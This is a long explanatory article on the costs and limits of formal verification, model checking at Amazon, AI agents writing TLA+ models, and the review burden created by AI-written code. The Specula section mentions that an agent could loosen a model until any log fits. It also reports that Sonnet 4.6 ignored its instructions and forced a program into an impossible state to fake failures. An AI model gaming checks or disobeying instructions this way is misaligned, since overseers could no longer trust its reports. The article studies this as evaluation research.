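Verdi's connecting code assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Another bug let a client hide extra commands inside a request. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could have made a bank repeat a transfer. One of IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted the tool.

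The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the most intricate part of such systems. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search may have missed some bugs. Still, the result suggests that testing after a proof should focus on the connecting code, specifications and tools. The faulty ones usually had only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit the researchers built to test them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

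Specifications can also contain mistakes that make a proof easier. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of code that other people had already verified. In some cases the program could never reach the point where the specification required a property to hold, so the check passed without testing that property.

### The objection of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, restate it, apply it and connect it with other results, not simply because someone has published it. Even then they can be wrong, and the flaw in one proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. They thought nobody would willingly read the long and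 tedious proof of a program, so it would never go through this process and people could only accept it on faith.

*Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, disputed the conclusion. Its writer later praised some of the paper's observations but complained that the paper contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive supporters of verification.

Proof assistants have since resolved much of the objection. Nobody has to read seL4's proof, because a small program checks every step, and anyone who doubts that program could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. But people still have to read the specification and judge whether it describes the kernel they want. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. The security theorems help because they are much shorter and easier to compare with what users need.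 De Millo and colleagues were right that confidence depends partly on human judgement, and many of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in places where developers had relied on that judgement.

seL4's record also contradicts their doubt that a modified program would be any easier to verify than the original. Re-proving the kernel took 17% of the original effort after the team added reply capabilities, and 32% of the effort up to that point after it added interrupts and address spaces. A computer re-checks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that no longer hold. The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than 600,000 by 2017, and the team kept them in step with the code throughout.

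Maintenance still limits what the team can do. In 2014 it had a version of the message route that took 188 cycles instead of 227, but hadn't proved it correct, partly because the gain might not justify the effort. A variant of seL4 for systems with strict deadlines appeared in 2018, and its verification was still in progress in 2025. By then seL4 was running in military aircraft and commercial electric cars, but Heiser and colleagues thought a proof like seL4's cost too much for most systems. They thought the cost might be justified for stable software that many other programs depend on.

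## What do lighter formal methods cost and return in industry?

Companies that want more certainty than testing gives, but can't afford a proof like seL4's, usually use a lighter method, such as checking a simplified model of the design, proving only a few properties of the code, or leaving most of the proving to an automatic solver. These methods can take weeks or months instead of years, but each leaves out something that a full proof covers.

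### How a model checker works

Suppose Alice has $100 in her account and requests two $100 transfers at the same moment, one from her phone and one from her laptop. For each request, the bank's program checks that the balance covers the amount, then subtracts it. The balance must never fall below zero.

A *model checker* takes a description of a design like this and works through every state it can reach. It starts with a balance of $100 and two waiting requests. Either request could pass its check first, so the model checker records both resulting states, then everything that could follow from each, and tests the rule about the balance every time. This design has 11 reachable states, and one of them breaks the rule. The model checker returns a shortest sequence that leads there:

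1. The phone's request checks the balance and finds $100.
2. The laptop's request checks the balance and finds $100.
3. The phone's request subtracts $100, which leaves zero.
4. The laptop's request subtracts $100, which leaves −$100.

If the programmer turns the check and the subtraction into a single step that nothing can interrupt, only five states remain, and none breaks the rule.

A tester could run the original program thousands of times without seeing this failure, because two requests rarely overlap by chance. The model checker searches for such overlaps systematically, but only within the model. Every request in this model is for $100, so the checker can't reveal Alice's trick of sending −$100.

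The number of states also grows quickly with the number of requests. Each request is waiting, checked, paid or refused, so ten requests have up to $4^{10}$ combinations, about a million, and twenty have up to about a trillion. Donaldson describes this *state explosion* as a basic limit on automatic methods. Some tools reduce it by treating similar parts as interchangeable. If all ten requests behave alike, only the number of requests in each condition matters, which leaves at most 286 combinations. The parts of real systems often differ, so engineers keep their models small mainly by leaving out detail.

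### Amazon's design models

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has checked designs this way since 2011. Its engineers write the designs in TLA+, a language that uses basic set theory and logic, and check them with a model checker called TLC. Newcombe and colleagues (2015) report in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that engineers at all levels learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks.

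One of the first successes was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had tested it with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. TLC, running on ten computers, found a way for the system to lose data that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug had 35 steps. A sequence that long could matter in practice, because Amazon's engineers had often seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

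Another engineer modelled an algorithm with a bug that had appeared only after months of testing. The engineer spent two weeks learning the language and writing the model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's fix, which had already passed review, didn't work. This is stronger evidence than the DynamoDB case, because we know how long testing took to find the same bug.

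By 2015, seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and Amazon Web Services (2023) counted more than 100 models in its code repositories. But *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once it spread beyond the first teams. Some early users had taught themselves at weekends, so they were probably keener than average. Since 2019, Amazon has developed a language called P, which describes a system as machines that send each other messages. Programmers find this more familiar than TLA+'s mathematics.

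Engineers use models to find bugs and also to try out faster designs that they would otherwise consider too risky. Through modelling, engineers on Amazon's Aurora database found a way to confirm some transactions in 1.5 network round trips instead of 2.

TLA+ was less helpful with a common kind of outage, in which a brief slowdown makes customers' programs repeat their requests and the repeated requests keep the servers overloaded. No step in such an outage breaks a logical rule. Amazon now uses simulations to study these failures.

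### Keeping the model and the code together

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code matches the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know". Even a model that matches at first becomes outdated when programmers change the code. In 2023, Amazon built PObserve, a tool that compares logs from a running system with its model in P. It can catch only mismatches that affect something the system did and recorded.

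In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) checked the actual code of their program ShardStore, which stores customers' data on disks for Amazon's S3 service. For each component, they wrote a much simpler program that should behave the same way. For example, an intricate index on disk should give the same answers as a plain lookup table in memory. Their tools ran random sequences of operations, including simulated crashes, on both versions and compared the results.

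They tested tasks that run at the same time with model checkers that run the real code in different orders. One of these checkers found a fault between two background tasks. The first had written new data to disk but hadn't yet recorded its location. The second, which reclaims unused space, found nothing pointing to the data and discarded it. The first task then recorded the location of data that no longer existed.

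The simple versions were 450 lines long, compared with 44,048 lines of ShardStore code. Together with the checks, they were 20% as long as the code. Two specialists worked on them for nine months and a third for three, or 21 person-months in total. That is about 0.04 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.3 for seL4's proof without its tools. The table applies these rates to the invented 5,000-line payment module, which took ten person-months to design and write.

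| Method | Person-months of checking | Ratio to design and writing |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ model of the design, three weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Checks against simple versions, at ShardStore's rate | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Full proof, at seL4's rate | 79 | 7.9 |

A small project would probably need more effort per line than ShardStore did, because the work of setting up the tools would be spread over fewer lines. The first two methods also supplement ordinary testing, and ShardStore has another 19,540 lines of conventional tests.

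The checks kept 16 issues out of production, at an average of 1.3 person-months each. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the simple versions. Inspections take far less time per defect, but most of these 16 issues could have lost or corrupted data. The count excludes bugs that developers caught on their own machines. The checks missed at least one bug they should have found, because every test used a cache so large that the code for handling missing entries rarely ran. A human reviewer spotted the bug.

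Bornholt and colleagues made the simple versions less likely to fall out of date by writing them in the same language as ShardStore and using them in its ordinary tests. A programmer who changes a component without updating its simple version will usually break the build.

### Proving a few properties of the code

Tokeneer decides whether to unlock the door of a secure area after checking a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint. The US National Security Agency paid the British firm Praxis to rewrite its core, to learn whether software could meet EAL5 certification requirements at a reasonable cost. Praxis wrote a 100-page mathematical specification, then programmed the core in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. SPARK's tools helped prove that the core was free of run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Praxis also proved some of the core's security properties.

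*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports 260 person-days of work for 9,939 lines of core code, or 38 lines a day from requirements to acceptance. At 20 working days a month and $200,000 per person-year, that is about $22 per line. Even with a laboratory's fee added, the cost would be far below the rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6.

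The figure of 38 lines a day counts about 42 days spent on support software and integration, and without them it would be 46. It also leaves out the work of an independent testing firm. Praxis recorded only 4% of its effort as system testing, while 25% is normal for its projects. Excluding the 42 days and raising testing to 25% of effort gives about 36 lines a day, close to the published figure. Some of the code is also repetitive. spinellis.gr's *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) points to a list of log files that would need 17 edits if their name changed, and argues that such lines inflate the productivity figure.

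As of 2006, nobody had found a defect in the core. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that outside researchers found five defects, three of them potential security weaknesses, after the whole project became public in 2008. That is one defect per 2,000 lines in code that many experts had examined with newer tools. Proving the remaining security properties would have exposed one of the three weaknesses.

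Tokeneer also allows a rough comparison with ordinary programming. The same engineers wrote the support software without formal methods, at 88 lines a day, and reviewers later found the most significant errors in that software. The formally developed part took about twice as much effort per line and had fewer serious errors. However, the two parts did different jobs, and Praxis was selling the method.

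A programming language can also do part of the proving. The Rust compiler ensures each piece of data has only one owner at a time. Ijaz, Boos and Zhong (2025), in *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness*, used this in the Theseus operating system to stop two parts of the system from controlling the same memory. The compiler couldn't tell whether two objects described overlapping memory, which had caused a real bug, so they used formal proof for that part. Their memory code has one line of proof for every 117 lines of code, while the proved kernel CertiKOS has 13 lines of proof per line of code. Much of this difference reflects a weaker guarantee, because Ijaz and colleagues trust the compiler and rely partly on informal arguments.

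### Proofs that break after unrelated edits

Dafny is a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code. Its tools turn each claim in a specification into formulas and pass them to a *solver*, a program that looks for a proof automatically. This saves a lot of work when it succeeds, but the solver's search depends on rules of thumb, so a harmless edit such as renaming a variable can make the solver fail on a claim it had already proved.

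Amazon used Dafny to rewrite its authorization program, which runs a billion times a second and decides whether a request may access a customer's data. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that as the project grew, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more stable by writing out steps by hand that it had left to the solver. The proofs in one module grew from 300 lines to 1,100, and the number of fragile claims across the project fell from 41 to 4.

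Amazon's rewrite took four years, and the paper about it has 38 authors, so the total effort may have been large. Only a third of the effort went into the specification, the code and its proofs, while another third went into a compiler that turns Dafny into readable Java, and the rest into testing. Before launch, Amazon ran the new program alongside the old one on live requests, which exposed seven mistakes in the specification but none in the proofs. The new program was three times as fast as the old one.

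Trained staff are also scarce. According to Amazon's 2025 article, universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. ShardStore's specialists trained ordinary engineers to take over, and in 2021 people without a background in formal methods were the most recent editors of 18% of the lines in the checks. Barnes thinks the biggest barrier is a lack of tools with long-term support, since a company may have to maintain a critical system for 20 years.

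### Who reports the results

Nearly all these figures come from companies describing their own projects or from people who built the tools, and companies have little reason to publish failed attempts. None of the projects had a second team do the same work without formal methods. Newcombe and colleagues are sure that other techniques would have missed certain bugs, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Two Amazon engineers who separately modelled the same algorithm did find the same bug, so the result didn't depend on one person's skill.

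Evidence from outside Amazon has the same weakness. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, on the website of TLA+ inventor Leslie Lamport, relays a report from Intel that, in the areas Intel had modelled, only one bug of a certain kind reached finished chips. In that case, the modellers had accepted a false claim that two parts of the chip would never interact. Donaldson names Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which checks whether Windows device drivers follow the operating system's rules, as one of the field's few successes, but gives no figures for its costs or results.

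Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, surveyed 32 verified systems in real use and often had to rely on the developers' own documents. They found no effort figures for eight. The effort for the others ranged from a quarter of a person-year to 250 person-years, the latter for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Because the range is so wide, a few well-known successes are a poor guide to how much effort a new project will take.

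### Models written by AI agents

Specula is a system in which AI agents write the TLA+ models. Its developers had previously spent months writing such models by hand. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe how it works:

1. Agents read a system's code, documents and bug reports, then write a model and the rules that the system must obey.
2. They add logging to the real program, run it, and check that the model allows everything the program did. An agent could cheat by loosening the model until any log fits, so Specula also checks that the model still obeys the rules.
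3. TLC looks for a sequence that breaks a rule, and an agent tries to make the real program fail in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB. Each run took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours. The median time was 3.7 hours, and the median cost was $57. Specula found 249 bugs, 42 of which were already known. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 when the paper appeared. Model checking found 200 of the bugs, and agents noticed the other 49 while reading the code or writing the models.

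On five of the systems, the researchers compared Specula with the same AI model working without it, and also tried Specula with weaker models.

| Set-up | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 3 | 2 |
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 0 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | – |

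Specula's developers ran this test themselves, but it is a more direct comparison than any in the older records. The cheaper AI model, Sonnet 4.6, cost more per bug, at about $59 compared with $16 for Opus 4.8. The six false alarms occurred when Sonnet 4.6 did not follow its instructions and forced the real program into an impossible state to make it fail.

Nobody knows how many bugs Specula missed. The agents decide which behaviour to model and which rules to check, so they can leave out the part with the bug. Fewer than 1% of the rules they wrote required that something must eventually happen, such as a reply to every request, although TLC also looks for deadlocks. Of the failures that TLC found, 90% took 18 steps or fewer. Specula might not be able to find a bug like DynamoDB's, which took 35 steps, though steps in different models aren't equally large.

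People still have to judge the results. In a library that comes with the compiler GCC, Specula found two bugs, one at least five years old. Confirming them took people an hour and a half, or 45 minutes per bug. At $200,000 per person-year, that time costs about $78 per bug, nearly five times as much as the computing for an average bug. At that pace, confirming all 249 bugs would take one person more than a month.

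## How has AI-written code changed the load on reviewers?

AI systems now write most of the new code at several of the companies that build them. Google's chief executive put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's president said at a conference that the share there was roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase.

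All three companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody has measured the share of code written by AI across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

The volume of code matters more to reviewers than the share written by AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Where engineers review each other's work, each also has eight times as much to read, so half an hour of reading a day would become four hours. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read any padded code. Some of the volume comes from extra work. In an earlier Anthropic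 staff survey, 27% of the work done with Claude was work that staff would not otherwise have done.

### Public pull requests

Most scholarly evidence comes from GitHub, where developers propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can discuss, merge or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, with reviews and comments for 33,596 of them, from projects starred by more than 100 users.

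Studies cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggest that maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same projects, and larger changes less often than small ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (61%) in popular projects from the AIDev dataset. Many rejections happen because the reviewer stops responding.

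A low merge rate doesn't always mean the code is bad. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, maintainers merged 41% of AI agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. When someone other than the author had approved the change, the rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%. The gap arose mainly among changes that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 12% of those when an agent had written them and 61% when a person had. Authors merged most of the latter themselves, skipping a check that the agents' changes had to pass.

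The choice of projects can also reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that configures servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests whose authors had used an agent without disclosing it, and 78.9% of human ones. But within the same project, after adjustments for size and other factors, the merge rate for undisclosed agent requests was 4 percentage points lower than for human requests. Developers evidently used agents more in projects that accept most requests.

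### How much code nobody reads

Estimates of the share of agent-written changes that no human reviews range from about one in seven to four in five. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses AIDev's popular projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) follows the full history of a different set of GitHub projects. Amplifying (2026), a website that tracks the use of AI tools, samples public requests by OpenAI's agent Codex.

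| Agents' changes | Period | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|
| AIDev's popular projects, merged or not | December 2024 to July 2025 | at least 60% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged | mid-2025 | over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged | early 2026 | about 14% |
| Amplifying, merged, all public projects | autumn 2026 | 81% |
| Amplifying, merged, company-owned or at least 10 stars | autumn 2026 | 71% |

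Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who reads and approves Copilot's change therefore looks like an independent reviewer, but if the same developer reads Codex's change just as carefully, GitHub treats the change as the developer's own work and may show no review at all. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice of who counts as a reviewer alone decides whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's.

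The projects differ too. Many public repositories have a single developer and nobody else to review changes, and half of Codex's pull requests in Amplifying's data are merged within eight minutes. The fall to 14%, about the same as for human changes, is good evidence that some projects, though not necessarily most, began to read agents' code after initially trusting it.

A recorded human review may also involve little actual reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, in projects that receive changes from both agents and people, 26% of human review comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. A person may write such a command after reading the change carefully, or just to have the agent fix a failing test.

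### Longer reviews, mostly waiting

For private code, the main evidence comes from companies that sell tools to measure or speed up software development. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises data from one of them, Faros AI, on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, median review time rose by 441.5% and merges without review rose by 31.3%. Agents' changes were 51% larger on average. *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* (Lines) reports a finding from LinearB, another such company, that teams merge AI-assisted changes at less than half the rate of human ones. Both companies benefit if customers believe that code review has serious problems.

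Extra reading explains only part of the 5.4-fold figure from Faros. A change that is 51% larger takes 51% longer to read at the same speed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, and if each round means reading everything again, the two effects together multiply reading time by only 1.7. Most of the rest is probably waiting, since the time before anyone starts a review roughly doubled in the Faros data.

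Public data fit this explanation. In a sample of 120 Codex changes that Amplifying took in August, those with a human review took a median of 4.1 hours to merge, compared with about 8 minutes for those without. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read more than 1,200 lines in 4.1 hours, so the reviewers probably weren't reading for most of that time. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that what is known when a request opens, such as its size and description, explained only a modest part of the time to merge. This suggests that much depends on when reviewers are free and how a team works.

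Waiting times can rise steeply even when the number of changes grows only a little. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and some take longer to read than others. If reviewers can handle $c$ changes a day and $a$ arrive, the average time from arrival to completed review is

$$T = \frac{1}{c-a} \text{ days}.$$

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, each change takes half a day to get through review. If arrivals rise by a fifth, to 9.6, each takes two and a half days, even though reviewers read as fast as before. A modest increase in changes could therefore account for most of what Faros measured.

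### What six reviewers can read

If more changes arrive than reviewers can handle, the formula stops working, because the queue never settles. Suppose a team has six reviewers who each read for two hours a day at 300 lines an hour, a careful pace. Together they cover

$$6 \times 2 \times 300 = 3{,}600$$

lines a day. If agents produce 50,000 lines a day, 46,400 of them, or 93%, go unread. After 20 working days the backlog is 928,000 lines. With the agents switched off, the six would need 258 working days to clear it, roughly a year. Working harder helps less than you might expect.

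| How the six reviewers work | Lines read per day | Share unread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours at 300 lines an hour | 3,600 | 93% |
| 2 hours at 1,000 lines an hour | 12,000 | 76% |
| 8 hours at 300 lines an hour | 14,400 | 71% |

The last two rows are also optimistic, because reviewers miss more defects when they read fast or for long stretches. Reading everything at the careful pace would take 84 reviewers.

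The figure of fifty thousand lines is high for a small team and is based on agents working largely unattended, but the problem starts at much lower volumes. In the payment module example, one careful reading took nearly twice as long as producing the code with an agent. At that ratio, a team that read everything would spend almost two-thirds of its time reading.

A team that can't hire enough reviewers has three ways to stop the backlog from growing. One is to accept fewer changes, which *The Final Bottleneck* recommends, citing the AI agent project OpenClaw and its more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many requests in such a queue become too outdated to merge, which wastes their authors' work. The Pi project automatically closes requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This keeps the queue short but also turns away some good contributions. To do this, the team in the example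 would have to cut its agents' output by 93%.

The team can also try to read faster. To cover 50,000 lines, each of the six would have to read about 4,200 an hour. Smart Bear doubted that reviewers reading at less than a quarter of that speed were looking at the code at all. Better explanations could raise the safe speed somewhat. Osmani points out that an agent's reasons for a change usually disappear once it has written the code, so the reviewer must work them out again. He suggests that the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out.

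Teams can also leave code unread or leave the reading to AI reviewers, either deliberately or without ever deciding to. Uber built a review inbox that estimates the risk of each change so that developers focus most on the dangerous ones. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays accounts of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. These accounts are anecdotal, but the practice would be hard to detect in the figures because each such approval counts as a human review.

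### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

The risk of leaving code unread depends on how good the code is. Developers of AI models often measure code quality with *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, nearly all of which had passed. The maintainers also reviewed human-written solutions that the projects had merged, without knowing which solutions were AI-written.

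Maintainers in a METR study would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which earlier reviewers had already approved. Some of the rejected AI solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults and broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which METR (2025) had counted as a failure in an earlier comparison.

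The gap is probably smaller now. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human authors usually revise their work. Anthropic says many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026, though this is their opinion of their own product. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one particular fix may also reject other valid fixes, and METR found this in one of the 27 problems it checked.

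Evidence from code already in use is mixed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line that people and agents added to 182 public projects over 13 months. Later changes replaced or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's, but within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of people's. A static analyser also gave 1.51 times as many severe security warnings per line for agents' code as for people's.

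After allowing for differences between projects, Xia and Miller estimated that the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agents' code, but the true difference could be from 5% to 112%. The estimate also depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on 854,139 lines from other projects in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They too found no clear difference in how long code lasts, but the bug-fix result changed with the method used to classify commits. Keyword rules matched human classifications poorly, while language models matched them about as well as people matched each other. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first and a language model only for unclear cases.

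AI-written code may have somewhat more bugs than human code, but the evidence for a large difference is weak. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reports 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted changes as in human-written ones, but it sampled only 470 changes.

For reviewers, the volume of code matters more than the difference in quality. If a team merges eight times as much code and the share needing a bug fix rises from the human rate of 2.7% to 4.0%, the number of lines to fix rises about twelvefold. It would rise eightfold even if the share stayed at 2.7%. Skipping review may make this worse. Xia and Miller found that each 10-point rise in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more later changes to agents' code, relative to people's. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review would have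 prevented the extra work.

### Was coding ever the bottleneck?

Some engineers think faster coding was never likely to deliver much. DX (2026), a company that measures developers' productivity, cites Microsoft research in which engineers spent only about 14% of their time writing code. If agents reduced that to zero and nothing else changed, the same engineers would get

$$\frac{1}{1-0.14} \approx 1.16$$

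times as much done. This is close to an estimate that Osmani cites from the analytics company GitClear: daily users of AI produce about four times as much code as non-users, but their real productivity rose only about 12% in a year.

Records of software builds also suggest that teams were starting more work than they could finish. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code, analysed 28 million automated runs. According to an article from O'Reilly, activity rose 59% on average, but the median team's activity fell 7% on the main branch, the version from which teams usually release. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

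The 14% argument depends on the assumption that AI helps only with writing code. The gain looks larger at Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that merging eight times as much code implies that agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about concise code is doubtful. Slow coding also kept the amount of reading manageable, even if it rarely delayed a release, because reviewers never received more code than their colleagues could type.

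Some teams cope with the extra code. In CircleCI's data, most of the growth went to the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) conclude that AI amplifies teams' existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong teams improve while struggling ones get worse. But Baolin and Harvey report in *Balancing AI tensions* that people DORA interviewed often use the time they save writing code to check it.

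Faros found instead that teams with mature engineering practices suffered as much as the rest. DORA relies largely on what people say about their own teams, and over 80% of its respondents believed that AI had made them more productive. Faros used activity records, which are less open to wishful thinking, but it counts a longer review as a problem even if the team still delivers more. Neither source settles whether good practice protects a team. The drop in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues observed is better evidence that projects can adapt, though they couldn't tell from GitHub's records how carefully reviewers read the code.

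## Can AI systems do the reviewing and bug-hunting?

If people can't read all the code that AI agents write, other AI agents could read it. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT to criticise AI-written code, and coding agents now come with a review command. Such agents can review each change before a project accepts it, but they have to keep up with new code. They can also search code already in use for vulnerabilities. That search can take longer, but somebody has to repair whatever the agents find.

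### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes CRBugBench, a test built from bugs that people had found in real projects. The researchers traced each bug to the change that introduced it, then had an AI agent review that change without telling it there was a bug. The public part of the test has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught the bug before the project merged the change in half of these cases, and people found it only later in the rest.

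The best agent, which used the model Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings for 71.9% of the changes. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Five months earlier, the best result from an older version of the model was 47.7%.

Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need 38 minutes for the median change of 189 lines, or about $66 of working time at $200,000 per person-year. A smaller model caught 56% of the bugs for about $0.62 a review. Switching that model from its minimum to its maximum reasoning setting raised its score from 36% to 57% but multiplied the cost by 23.

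The agents scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on 800 changes from a large company's private code than on the public projects. In the private code, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the public projects, but the researchers calculate that this explains only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen the public projects, including the later fixes, during training. If so, the public scores are too high, and a company should expect scores closer to the private ones.

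Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they seldom missed a bug because they looked in the wrong place. They spent just 8% of their steps running code and sometimes relied on what they read instead. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both described its intended behavior. A comment saying "the amount is always positive here" might similarly lead an agent to miss Alice's transfer of −100 dollars.

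Other tests give lower figures. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best systems found about a third of 174 known defects, all of which human reviewers had already missed. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a second agent revised the code by following the AI reviewer's comments, and the researchers then ran tests on the result. By that measure, the AI reviewers found about 40% of the issues. Both studies used older models than Claude Opus 5.

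### Whether the comments are worth reading

An AI reviewer can write sensible comments and still miss most of the bugs. In a test by Pereira and colleagues, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, yet AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that tried it and looked only at the comments would probably be satisfied with it.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements. Figures for commercial tools vary widely. Osmani relays Anthropic's report that its engineers marked under 1% of its review tool's findings as wrong. He also cites an outside benchmark in which only about 49% of the findings of another tool, CodeRabbit, were right. Anthropic's figure is probably too favourable, because engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking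 it, as they can with warnings from static analysers.

Whether developers act on a comment is an imperfect measure of its quality. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but they also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and took longer on average to close their pull requests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the AI suggestions developers adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human suggestions they adopted.

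CRBugBench also estimates what people and AI could catch together. The researchers chose the sample so that people alone had caught 50% of the bugs. The best agent caught 64.2% of the rest, for a combined total of 82.1%. This assumes that people would still catch everything they caught before and would act on every correct finding. A controlled experiment cited in the paper gives reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. The reviews seem to have drawn their attention to whatever the AI had mentioned.

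Somebody also has to read the comments. The best agent in CRBugBench wrote about six findings per change. Tencent's staff spend 10 minutes on each warning from a static analyser. At that rate, checking six findings would take an hour, which is longer than reading the median change takes. The hypothetical team with six reviewers and 50,000 new lines a day would have about 265 median-sized changes a day. AI reviews of them would cost only about $790 a day but produce around 1,660 findings. Reading those would take 28 hours even at one minute each, and the six reviewers have 12 hours a day between them.

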